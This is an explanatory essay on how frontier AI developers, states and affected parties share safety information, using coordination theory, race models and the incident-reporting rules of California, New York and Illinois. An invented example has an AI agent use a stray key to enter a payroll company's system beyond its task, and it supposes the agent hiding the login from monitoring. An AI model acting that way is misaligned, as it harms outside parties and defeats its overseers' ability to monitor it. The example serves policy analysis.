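# Transparency and information sharing in AI coordination without a central coordinator

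## What must the parties see if no one coordinates them?

In AI governance, transparency means that the companies building AI systems let outsiders see facts about those systems and about their own conduct. Any release of such facts, to the public or to a single recipient, is a disclosure. Information sharing, a related practice, is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, whether or not something has just gone wrong. Both matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their mistakes can harm people who never dealt with them.

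No single body directs AI companies, the governments that regulate them, and the firms and citizens affected by what they do. Each decides for itself, partly by watching the others. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this arrangement "partisan mutual adjustment", and his theory offers a fairly precise way to ask how much the parties must see.

### Coordination without a coordinator

Lindblom set out the theory at length in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). His central claim was that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully fix how they must treat one another. Scharpf and Mohr (1994) quote and then test this claim in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*. "Partisan" means only that each party pursues its own aims. In a 1983 talk at the University of Minnesota, Lindblom gave everyday examples: pedestrians hurrying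 towards each other on a busy sidewalk manage to get past one another, and a string quartet plays without a conductor (notes in Kolderie 1983, *Two Different Ways of Doing Something*).

Lindblom counted a set of decisions as coordinated if adjustments within it avoid, reduce, offset or outweigh some of the harm that one decision does to another, even if the decision-makers agree on nothing. Greenwood (2015), in *Governance, Coordination, and Evaluation*, points out that Lindblom distinguished coordination from consistency, so decision-makers may coordinate while weighing the same values quite differently. Two AI laboratories could therefore disagree about how much risk is tolerable and still coordinate in this sense, provided that each takes some account of what the other has done.

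### Adapting to others, or getting them to change

Lindblom listed twelve methods of mutual adjustment and sorted them into two classes. In adaptive adjustment, a party takes the decisions of others as given and fits its own decisions around them. In manipulated adjustment, it tries to get the others to decide differently.

In parametric adjustment, the simplest adaptive method, a party responds to what others have decided and what it expects them to decide. It doesn't try to influence them or care how its own choice affects them. In deferential adjustment, a party still adapts to others' decisions but avoids choices that would harm what they value. A small game from Scharpf and Mohr's computer simulation shows how the need for information grows from one method to the next. Four players, A to D, have two options each, and their payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 100. At the start, the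 payoffs are 20, 69, 46 and 18. If A switches to its other option, they become 97, 29, 52 and 0.

Under parametric adjustment, A needs to know only the current position and its own gain from switching. That gain is 77, so A switches. B's payoff has now dropped to 29. B looks at the new position, sees that switching would raise its payoff to 76, and switches. The game stops there because no player can do better by moving alone. B did not need to know A's payoffs or predict A's move, but it did have to see that A had moved.

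Under deferential adjustment, A is not allowed to switch, because B would lose 40 and D would lose 18. A has to know about those losses, or B and D have to hear of the plan in time to object. If A can instead pay compensation, which is one of the manipulated methods, it can cover both losses and keep 19 for itself. But then the exact sums matter, and B and D have a reason to overstate their losses.

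Other ways of inducing change require the parties to know other things. Lindblom's earlier paper, *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), illustrates persuasion between partisans with a senator who wants lower taxes and who appeals to a high-spending colleague's values or points out convenient facts. The senator has to know what the colleague cares about and have facts the colleague will believe. Bargaining, by which Lindblom meant the exchange of threats and promises, also requires knowing whether the other side can do what it threatens or promises, and afterwards whether it did.

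A party can also move first and let the others adapt to its decision. Scharpf and Mohr describe this in international telecommunications, where several committees write overlapping technical standards. Whichever committee is furthest along fixes its standard, and the others build on it. No one merged the committees or set up a liaison body. This works because the committees share members, so everyone knows what the other committees are doing.

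None of this guarantees a good result. In the four-player game, the players reach the highest total payoff available, but Scharpf and Mohr warn that this is not typical. With more players and more options, parametric adjustment often never reaches a stable outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, even far-sighted and fully rational players can all end up worse off than they began. This is one reason to doubt that better information always helps rivals.

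### How much information is enough

Without a central coordinator, no party needs all the facts, but each needs reliable ones about whatever affects its next decision. This reconciles two claims by Lindblom. In the 1961 paper, he claimed that coordination of this kind makes no "staggering demands for information", because nobody has to assemble the whole picture. In 1983, by Kolderie's account, he agreed with a questioner that it requires a highly developed exchange of information, and added that "good information is essential" for the people involved.

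The rest of his 1983 answer is harder to accept. He argued that people inside a hierarchy have an interest in distorting the information they pass up and down, whereas people in mutual adjustment need good information. But people who need good information from others don't necessarily want to share their own. Scharpf and Mohr observe that negotiators dividing up gains do better when they withhold information and understate their interest in a deal. Companies that compete for the same customers are in much the same position.

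Much of Lindblom's optimism also depends on fixing problems after they occur. In his 1961 example, officials plan a highway programme without considering church attendance. Years later, churchmen notice that people drive on Sundays and look for a remedy, without needing to trace the problem to the highways. *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics* (Bendor and Moe, 1985) presents a formal model based on a similar idea, in which agencies, legislators and interest groups know little about one another and simply do more of whatever paid off last time. Learning only from consequences may be good enough for road budgets, but it is too late when one bad decision could cause severe and irreversible harm. In such cases, parties need to see some things before the damage occurs, including one another's plans and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

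### The parties and the facts they need

Four kinds of party have to adjust to one another over frontier AI. One of them, the affected party, is an outside person or organisation whose systems or interests an incident touched. The table lists one typical decision for each party.

| Party | A decision it takes in response to others | Facts it most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (frontier developer) | Whether to delay a model or strengthen its safeguards after a rival's similar model misbehaves | Incidents, capabilities, safeguards |
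| State | Whether to tighten its rules, or warn other states, as developers approach a dangerous capability | Capabilities, plans, internal use |
| Affected party | Whether to cut off access, replace passwords or warn its own customers | Incidents |
| The public | Whether to rely on a product, and what to demand of companies and legislators | Safeguards, capabilities, incidents |

Capabilities are what a model can do, including what it could do for someone with bad intentions. Outsiders usually learn about them from a system card, a document the developer publishes with the model that describes its capabilities, testing and safeguards. System cards began as a voluntary custom, but they can now also include legally required information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and *California Moves to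 Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note from the law firm Goodwin, explains that developers may put the report's contents in a system card.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and guarding the files that contain it against theft. A system card covers the safeguards on one model. An outsider who wants to know the general policy has to read the developer's safety framework, its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, SB 53 requires large developers to have this document, which it calls a "frontier AI framework", and to review it every year.

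Plans are what a developer intends to train, release or stop doing, and when. Lindblom's definition of parametric adjustment includes them, since a party adjusts to expected decisions as well as past ones. A safety framework is partly a plan for the steps a developer will take if a model reaches a given level of danger. But a company has good reason to keep its release dates and the size of its next training run secret, because rivals would find those facts the most useful.

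Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before its release or without releasing it at all. Such a model can write the company's software and run its experiments while outsiders don't know that it exists. System cards are of little help because they normally appear at release. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, a Californian framework must cover how the developer decides to use a model extensively inside the company and how it manages the catastrophic risks of doing so. But under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers send summaries of their actual assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. A rival or a citizen can therefore read the policy on internal use without learning what the developer found when it applied the policy.

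The fifth kind of fact is incidents, which are harmful or dangerous events that have already happened. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority that one has occurred. Laws define which events must be reported, but they leave out some that other parties would badly want to know about.

### Four routes for a disclosure

A developer can publish a fact, report it to an authority, exchange it with other developers, or notify an affected party. The fact's effect depends on who receives it.

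Public release reaches every party in the table at once. It also reaches people who would misuse the information, so developers tend to cut the technical detail that a defender would need to act. A confidential report to an authority can keep that detail, but it may not lead to coordination. Lindblom depicted two forms of coordination in 1983. In central coordination, information flows into the centre and instructions flow back out; in mutual adjustment, information flows between the independent parties. A confidential report sends information into the centre, so neither form occurs unless the authority then gives an instruction or passes on a warning.

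Developers can share the most detail with each other because both sides understand the technology, but they are also competitors. Scharpf and Mohr cite a case in which competing firms did research together only after it became clear that all of them were still very far from a marketable product. Frontier developers, by contrast, already sell rival products. Scharpf and Mohr also warn that negotiating groups are even more likely than single actors to ignore the harm they do to outsiders. Developers could therefore share information well with each other and still leave affected parties uninformed.

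Notifying a party affected by an incident informs someone with a direct reason to act. But the sender has to know who was affected, and others with the same weakness don't learn about it.

### From event to reaction

Six steps separate an event from another party's adjustment to it. Someone has to detect the event, recognise that it is important and disclose it, and someone else has to receive the disclosure, understand it and act.

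Take an invented case. A developer runs an unreleased model inside the company as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The agent's instructions are to speed up some software tests. It finds an access key that a payroll company carelessly left in a public file, logs in to the company's system and copies some sample data. With the same key it could have altered the pay records of 300 employers. It alters none, so the event is a near miss. If every step works, the payroll company cancels the key that day, rival developers check whether their own agents pick up stray keys, and the authority warns other companies. A break at any step prevents some or all of this:

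1. Detection. The developer keeps no log of the agent's outside connections. Nobody can react, and the key still works.
2. Recognition. An engineer sees the login, takes it for a badly configured test, corrects the configuration and closes the ticket. The developer has adjusted. No one else can.
3. Disclosure. The head of security sees how serious it was, but the lawyers ask whether the company has to report an event in which nothing broke. The question is realistic: among the amendments to SB 53 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed, one narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. The company decides to say nothing.
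4. Receipt. The developer writes to the payroll company's general support address, where the message waits for nine days. Or it reports only to the authority, and the payroll company never hears.
5. Understanding. The message mentions "anomalous third-party access" and omits the key and the time of the login, so the payroll company can't find the event in its records. Two months later a rival reads the same phrase in a system card and can't tell whether its own agents would do such a thing.
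6. Action. The payroll company knows exactly which key to cancel, but cancelling it would hold up the month-end pay run, so it waits a week. The rival knows what to check, but the check would delay a launch.

If each of the six steps in this chain works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 53% of the time. The reporting lag, the time between an event and a given party learning of it, also differs from party to party. For the same login, it might be an hour for the developer, nine days for the payroll company and two months for the rival.

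Greenwood's distinction between lacking knowledge and lacking an incentive to use it helps sort these failures. Better logs would fix the first step, and clearer reporting duties and fuller notices could fix the next four. The rival that delays its check already has all the facts it needs, so further disclosure would not change its decision unless it also changed what the rival stands to lose by delaying.

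## When does more information help rivals, and when does it make things worse?

A laboratory that puts off safety work has little to lose unless others notice and respond. How quickly they must notice to deter the delay depends on how much the laboratory gains in the meantime, and a small model gives the exact relationship.

### How long a lag restraint can survive

The model is an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs invented for illustration. Every month, two laboratories each choose between restraint, which could mean running a full set of safety tests before each release, and racing, which means skipping them. If both choose restraint, each gets R that month. If both race, each gets P, which is less than R. A laboratory that races while its rival holds back gets T, which is more than R. The one that holds back alone gets less than P, so it would rather race too once it knows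 its rival is racing. Each laboratory values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff this month, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient laboratory.

Now suppose one laboratory starts racing in secret. Its rival finds out after L months, which is the reporting lag, and then races for good. The cheat gets T for L months and P in every month after that. If it had kept to restraint, it would have got R every month. A payoff of 1 a month for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, and the same payoff for only L months is worth (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

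R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + P·δ^L/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, restraint survives a lag of six months (0.9^6 is about 0.53) but not seven (0.48). If δ is 0.8, it survives only three. Raising T to 9 pushes the bound up to 0.75, and then even the more patient pair can tolerate just two months. Fast news is most valuable where a secret lead would pay best. (The same logic helps sellers keep prices high when they can watch one another's, so restraint among competitors isn't always good for everyone else.)

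The model overstates how easily restraint can be sustained, because it assumes that the rival can always retaliate. If six months of secret racing gave a laboratory a permanent lead, the rival's threat to race afterwards would do little to deter it.

### What false alarms do

Suppose that each month there is also a probability q that a false report convinces both laboratories that the other is cheating, so that both race for good from the following month. Restraint now survives from one month to the next only with probability 1 − q. The condition keeps its form, but δ(1 − q) replaces δ:

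[δ(1 − q)]^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When δ is 0.9, false alarms in 5% of months reduce the longest tolerable lag from six months to four, and false alarms in 10% of months reduce it to three. Even when nobody has a reason to cheat, a 5% false alarm rate ends restraint after 20 months on average.

The obvious remedy is a milder response, in which both laboratories race for K months and then go back to restraint. That still deters cheating if the cheat's gain during the lag is no larger than its later loss:

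(T − R)(1 − δ^L) ≤ (R − P)·δ^L·(1 − δ^K).

With the original payoffs and δ at 0.9, a lag of one month needs a penalty of only two months, a lag of three months needs five, and a lag of six months needs 21. Quick reports therefore have a second benefit, because they allow rivals to use shorter penalties, which do less harm when imposed by mistake. But an authority that waits to confirm a report before passing it on reduces q and increases L, and the right balance depends on numbers that nobody has for AI.

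### When rivals learn how close they are

The lag model is about a rival's conduct, meaning what it is doing. A laboratory can also learn about a rival's position, meaning how close the rival is to a powerful system, and this knowledge can be dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also feel enmity, e, towards each other, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

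Armstrong and his co-authors solved the game for three levels of knowledge about the teams' capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster probability of 0 if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

Making capabilities public lowers the risk when the leading team is far ahead and raises it when the race is close. For example, a leading team with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk, regardless of its rival's capability. If capabilities are public, its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Against a rival at 0.2, it chooses full safety and the risk disappears. Against a rival at 1.2, its lead is only 0.3, so it cuts safety to 0.3 and runs a 70% risk.

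Even in this model, public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the formulas give a disaster probability of 78% when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals need to reach any agreement.

In this race, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption for a race between two states. Better performance only improves a state's odds of winning, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets by how much. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and about 88% of the time when m is 20.

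This changes whether public information makes the race safer. With e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, two closely matched states gain little from cutting corners, so they mostly don't, and a state that knows it is far behind has no reason to. As m grows without limit, public knowledge is riskier if capabilities vary widely enough. A state that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. As the range of capabilities widens, races between two weak states become rare faster than close races do. Complete ignorance is no riskier than private knowledge at any value of m, but no real laboratory could choose to know nothing about its own capability.

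Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They illustrate the opposite effect with the space race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it sped up.

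These cases fit the theory but hardly test it, because there is only one for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private). The harder problem for AI is that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, as Emery-Xu and colleagues admit. They expect it to be low early in a field's development and high when researchers know what will work and the race is nearly over. If they are right, publishing rivals' capabilities becomes riskier as the most dangerous systems get closer.

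### Public news that everyone follows

Information can also do harm when nobody is racing, because people put too much weight on what they know everyone else has seen. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who each want to match their action to the true state of the world but also to stay close to what the others do. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also sees a private one. Both signals contain random error, and a signal is more precise when its error tends to be smaller.

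In equilibrium, the weight that each person gives to the public signal is

α/[α + β(1 − r)],

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private one, and r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to stay close to others. Someone who cared only about the truth would use α/(α + β). If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.8, people put a weight of 83% on the public signal, although its quality justifies only 50%. They aren't being irrational. The public signal is simply the better guide to what everyone else will do.

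This can make a poor announcement worse than none. Suppose r is still 0.8, private signals have a precision of 1, and harm is the average squared distance between actions and the truth. With no announcement, the harm is 1. An announcement with a precision of 0.1 raises it to about 1.56, because people give the announcement a third of the weight when its precision justifies only an eleventh. An announcement as precise as the private signals lowers the harm to 0.72. With these values, an announcement reduces the harm only if its precision is above 0.6.

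Morris and Shin also found that if people have no private information, a more precise public signal always helps. The better their private information is, the more likely extra public information is to lower welfare. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, disputed the warning, arguing that authorities know enough for their announcements to do good on balance. The arithmetic above partly supports him, since an announcement does harm only if it is clearly worse than what people already know.

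A hurried public notice about an AI incident could blame the wrong fault. Every laboratory might then check for that fault, partly because none wants to be the one that ignored it, and neglect better evidence in its own logs. Morris and Shin describe the same dilemma in official statistics, where early figures are useful but noisy. Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought the monthly noise was making markets too volatile. But Morris and Shin's result also assumes that matching what others do has no value for society as a whole. When several companies have to close the same security hole at the same time, following a common signal is useful in itself.

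### Inspection that exposes too much

A government or rival that doesn't trust announcements may want to inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that states often refuse inspections, even when an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race, because inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another could monitor it. An agreement can hold only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it, but doesn't reveal so much that the second state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. They call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the first state can safely accept, no agreement is possible.

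The lag model illustrates the first requirement. If discovery comes by chance instead of after a fixed number of months, then with the original payoffs and δ at 0.9, a monthly chance of about 11% is enough to deter cheating. That is fairly low, which fits a surprising result in Coe and Vaynman's paper that some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if monitoring revealed nothing else. On their account, the obstacle to agreement is the other secrets that monitoring would expose.

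Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and would have gained enormously from proving it. But Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use intrusive inspections to help overthrow it, so it obstructed them. The United States couldn't be sure that the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which each could count through its own intelligence without sending inspectors.

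Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets to be worst when the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products and kept alongside other secrets. Frontier AI probably has all four features. An inspector checking whether a laboratory is training a forbidden model may have to look at the same code, data and computers that hold its most valuable commercial secrets. The problem may be harder in practice than in their model, which includes missed cheating but not false accusations. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off eased between the two rounds of US–Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles, which made a treaty with inspections possible. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can also lead adversaries to accept monitoring.

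### When there are more than two parties

Adding parties creates a different problem that better information about rivals may not fix. Scharpf and Mohr built their simulation to test Lindblom's claim that mutual adjustment serves the general welfare. They objected that each of his methods, used alone, either achieves little or requires negotiations that become unmanageable as the group grows.

The simulation is harsher than real life, because every player's choice affects every other player's payoff. Players always make the move that is best for them at that moment. Scharpf and Mohr varied the number of players and the rules for moving. In the table, each player has two options. The gains are average improvements in the players' joint payoff from a random starting point, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 is the best.

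| Players | Free moves: games out of 100 that settled | Moves subject to veto: average gain | Veto with compensation: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 11 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Play can also settle on a worse outcome. In a separate set of 60 games with three players and three options each, 28 settled, and five of those left the players worse off in total than when they started.

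Combining methods worked far better. Scharpf and Mohr let a small group of players plan jointly, gave everyone else a veto over moves that would hurt them, and allowed the group to pay compensation. With eight players and three options each, a group of only two or three reached between two thirds and three quarters of the best possible joint payoff. They concluded that Lindblom's optimism was justified, but only for methods used together and under suitable rules.

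Those rules are hard to meet because someone has to protect outsiders from harm they haven't agreed to, and an outside company whose systems an AI agent enters by accident can't object beforehand. The simulation also assumes that reporting gains and losses honestly has no downside for the players. Its players care only about their own payoffs, whereas laboratories that mainly want to beat each other could reject a deal that benefits both.

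### Position, conduct or safeguards?

The case for sharing information is strongest for facts about conduct. These help when rivals expect to go on dealing with each other, can respond to cheating and believe the reports they receive. The case weakens if the race has a known finish. In the last month before one laboratory wins for good, nobody can punish cheating, so neither rival holds back. Both foresee this, which removes the reason for restraint in the month before, and so on back to the start. Both kinds of openness therefore work badly in a highly decisive race with a known finish, because news of a rival's position intensifies the race and news of a rival's conduct no longer restrains anyone.

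Information about where rivals stand in the race helps when one side is far ahead or when small leads matter little. It may also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, analyses a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, such a pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two, so they need some idea of the gap to know whether a deal is worth attempting.

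The effect of sharing information about safeguards is harder to judge, because the race models vary what teams know about capabilities, not what they know about each other's precautions. The effect depends on whether a laboratory reveals how strict its safeguards are or how they work. In a one-off race, revealing strictness can help a rival win by being less careful. In the game that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team with a capability of 1.5 and full safety, which is 1, scores 0.5. If a rival with a capability of 1.2 sees this, it can choose a safety level of 0.6, score 0.6 and win. When rivals compete repeatedly, the same information is evidence of restraint, and each can make its own caution conditional on the other's.

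Revealing how a safeguard works can help in both settings, because it lets teams be safer while losing less performance. Suppose the teams shared a method that halved the performance they lose at any given level of safety. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, this has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster falls from 33% to 8% if each knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if each knows both. The calculation assumes that both teams can use the method equally well and that it reveals nothing about how to build a more capable system. If it did, the weaker team might catch up, which would make the race closer and therefore more dangerous.

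## What must developers disclose under American law, and to whom?

The main US disclosure duties written for frontier developers come from three states, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois, both based largely on California's, take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts, and SB 53 tried to implement their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill a "very light-touch approach". It requires developers to explain how they manage risk but doesn't set a standard they have to meet.

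### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months for that. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer", so the law can apply to a company long before it has a model to release.

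The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue would be exempt from these duties, however capable its models were.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

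- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

### What anyone can read

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of internal use. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Rivals, other governments and the public can read these documents.

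The developer must also comply with its framework, which makes its published commitments legally binding, but it chooses those commitments itself. If a framework commits the company to a specific response at a specific threshold, rivals can predict what the company will do and the state can check whether it did it. A vague framework is much less useful to both, and SB 53 doesn't clearly prohibit one.

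A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A rival or foreign government can learn something about a model's dangerous capabilities from these summaries, but only at release. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no report.

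Developers may redact whatever they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader therefore usually knows that something is missing but can't judge whether it mattered.

### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. These rules give outsiders some reason to believe what developers say, but they do little to stop developers from withholding information, since a company that doesn't mention a worrying test result outside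 its required reports hasn't obviously made a false statement.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier draft allowed $10 million. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine alone won't deter such a company from a violation if delaying a launch to comply would cost it more. A lawsuit would also make the violation public, which may worry some companies more than the fine.

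The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The summaries cover only the risks that the developers looked for.

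Earlier drafts would have made these assessments public. Under the final law, the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and nobody can obtain the summaries through a public records request. SB 53 expressly lets the office forward incident reports to other parts of government, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries.

For rivals, this is probably the law's most serious omission, because much of the conduct they would want to watch happens before release. Under SB 53, they instead see a policy in advance and an assessment of the finished model, from which they can learn more about how far ahead a competitor is than about how carefully it developed the model.

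### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
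4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after harm has occurred. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model but hadn't yet used them to hurt anyone, the first would not require a report. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and only if the developer notices the deception and decides that it points to a risk of catastrophe.

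The invented agent that used a stray key to enter a payroll company's system neither injured nor deceived anyone, so its developer would have nothing to report. If the agent had hidden the login from the company's monitoring, the fourth limb might apply, but the developer's lawyers could argue that one concealed login doesn't show a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

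SB 53's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly. Their definition also counts property damage from stolen weights and covers foundation models below the frontier threshold. The reporting duty uses the narrower definition.

### Fifteen days, or one

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that overlooks an incident for six months can lawfully report it six and a half months after it happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than the office.

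The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to identify who was affected or include the technical details that others would need to protect themselves. Members of the public, including affected companies, can also file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers. SB 53 doesn't require the state or the developer to inform affected companies.

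The office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The list of recipients doesn't include rival developers, affected parties or foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

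The California Legislature justified this secrecy by arguing that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That risk is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness that others could still exploit. It is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident occurred, and it doesn't justify leaving the victim uninformed.

From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This is the only regular way news of reported incidents could reach rivals and the public, and it will be slow. An incident reviewed just after one report may not appear until the next, a year later, while even the more patient laboratories in the lag model could tolerate a delay of only six months. A laboratory also can't tell from an anonymous total which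 rival to respond to, and may not be able to tell what to check in its own systems. Legislators could still use the report to see whether incidents are becoming more common.

California could eventually receive less information than it does now. The office may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require developers to send reports to California.

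### New York and Illinois

New York's Governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she thought the original was not specific enough, and that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it with California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

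New York and California differ most on how quickly developers must report incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must also file a statement with the department before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and privately or closely held companies must disclose their owners in it. The department has broad power to make rules, so it may be able to ask for more detail later without a new law.

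Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It too has a 72-hour deadline, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General as recipients. The agency also receives regular summaries of risks from internal use.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
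|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Definitions largely aligned with California's | Frontier developers; audit duty if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Trigger for a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Critical safety incident, in a law modelled on California's |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
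| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Public access | Frameworks and release reports; anonymised incident summaries from 2027 | Frameworks and release reports; annual reports by the office from 2028 | Frameworks and release reports; rules on publishing audit results |
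| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

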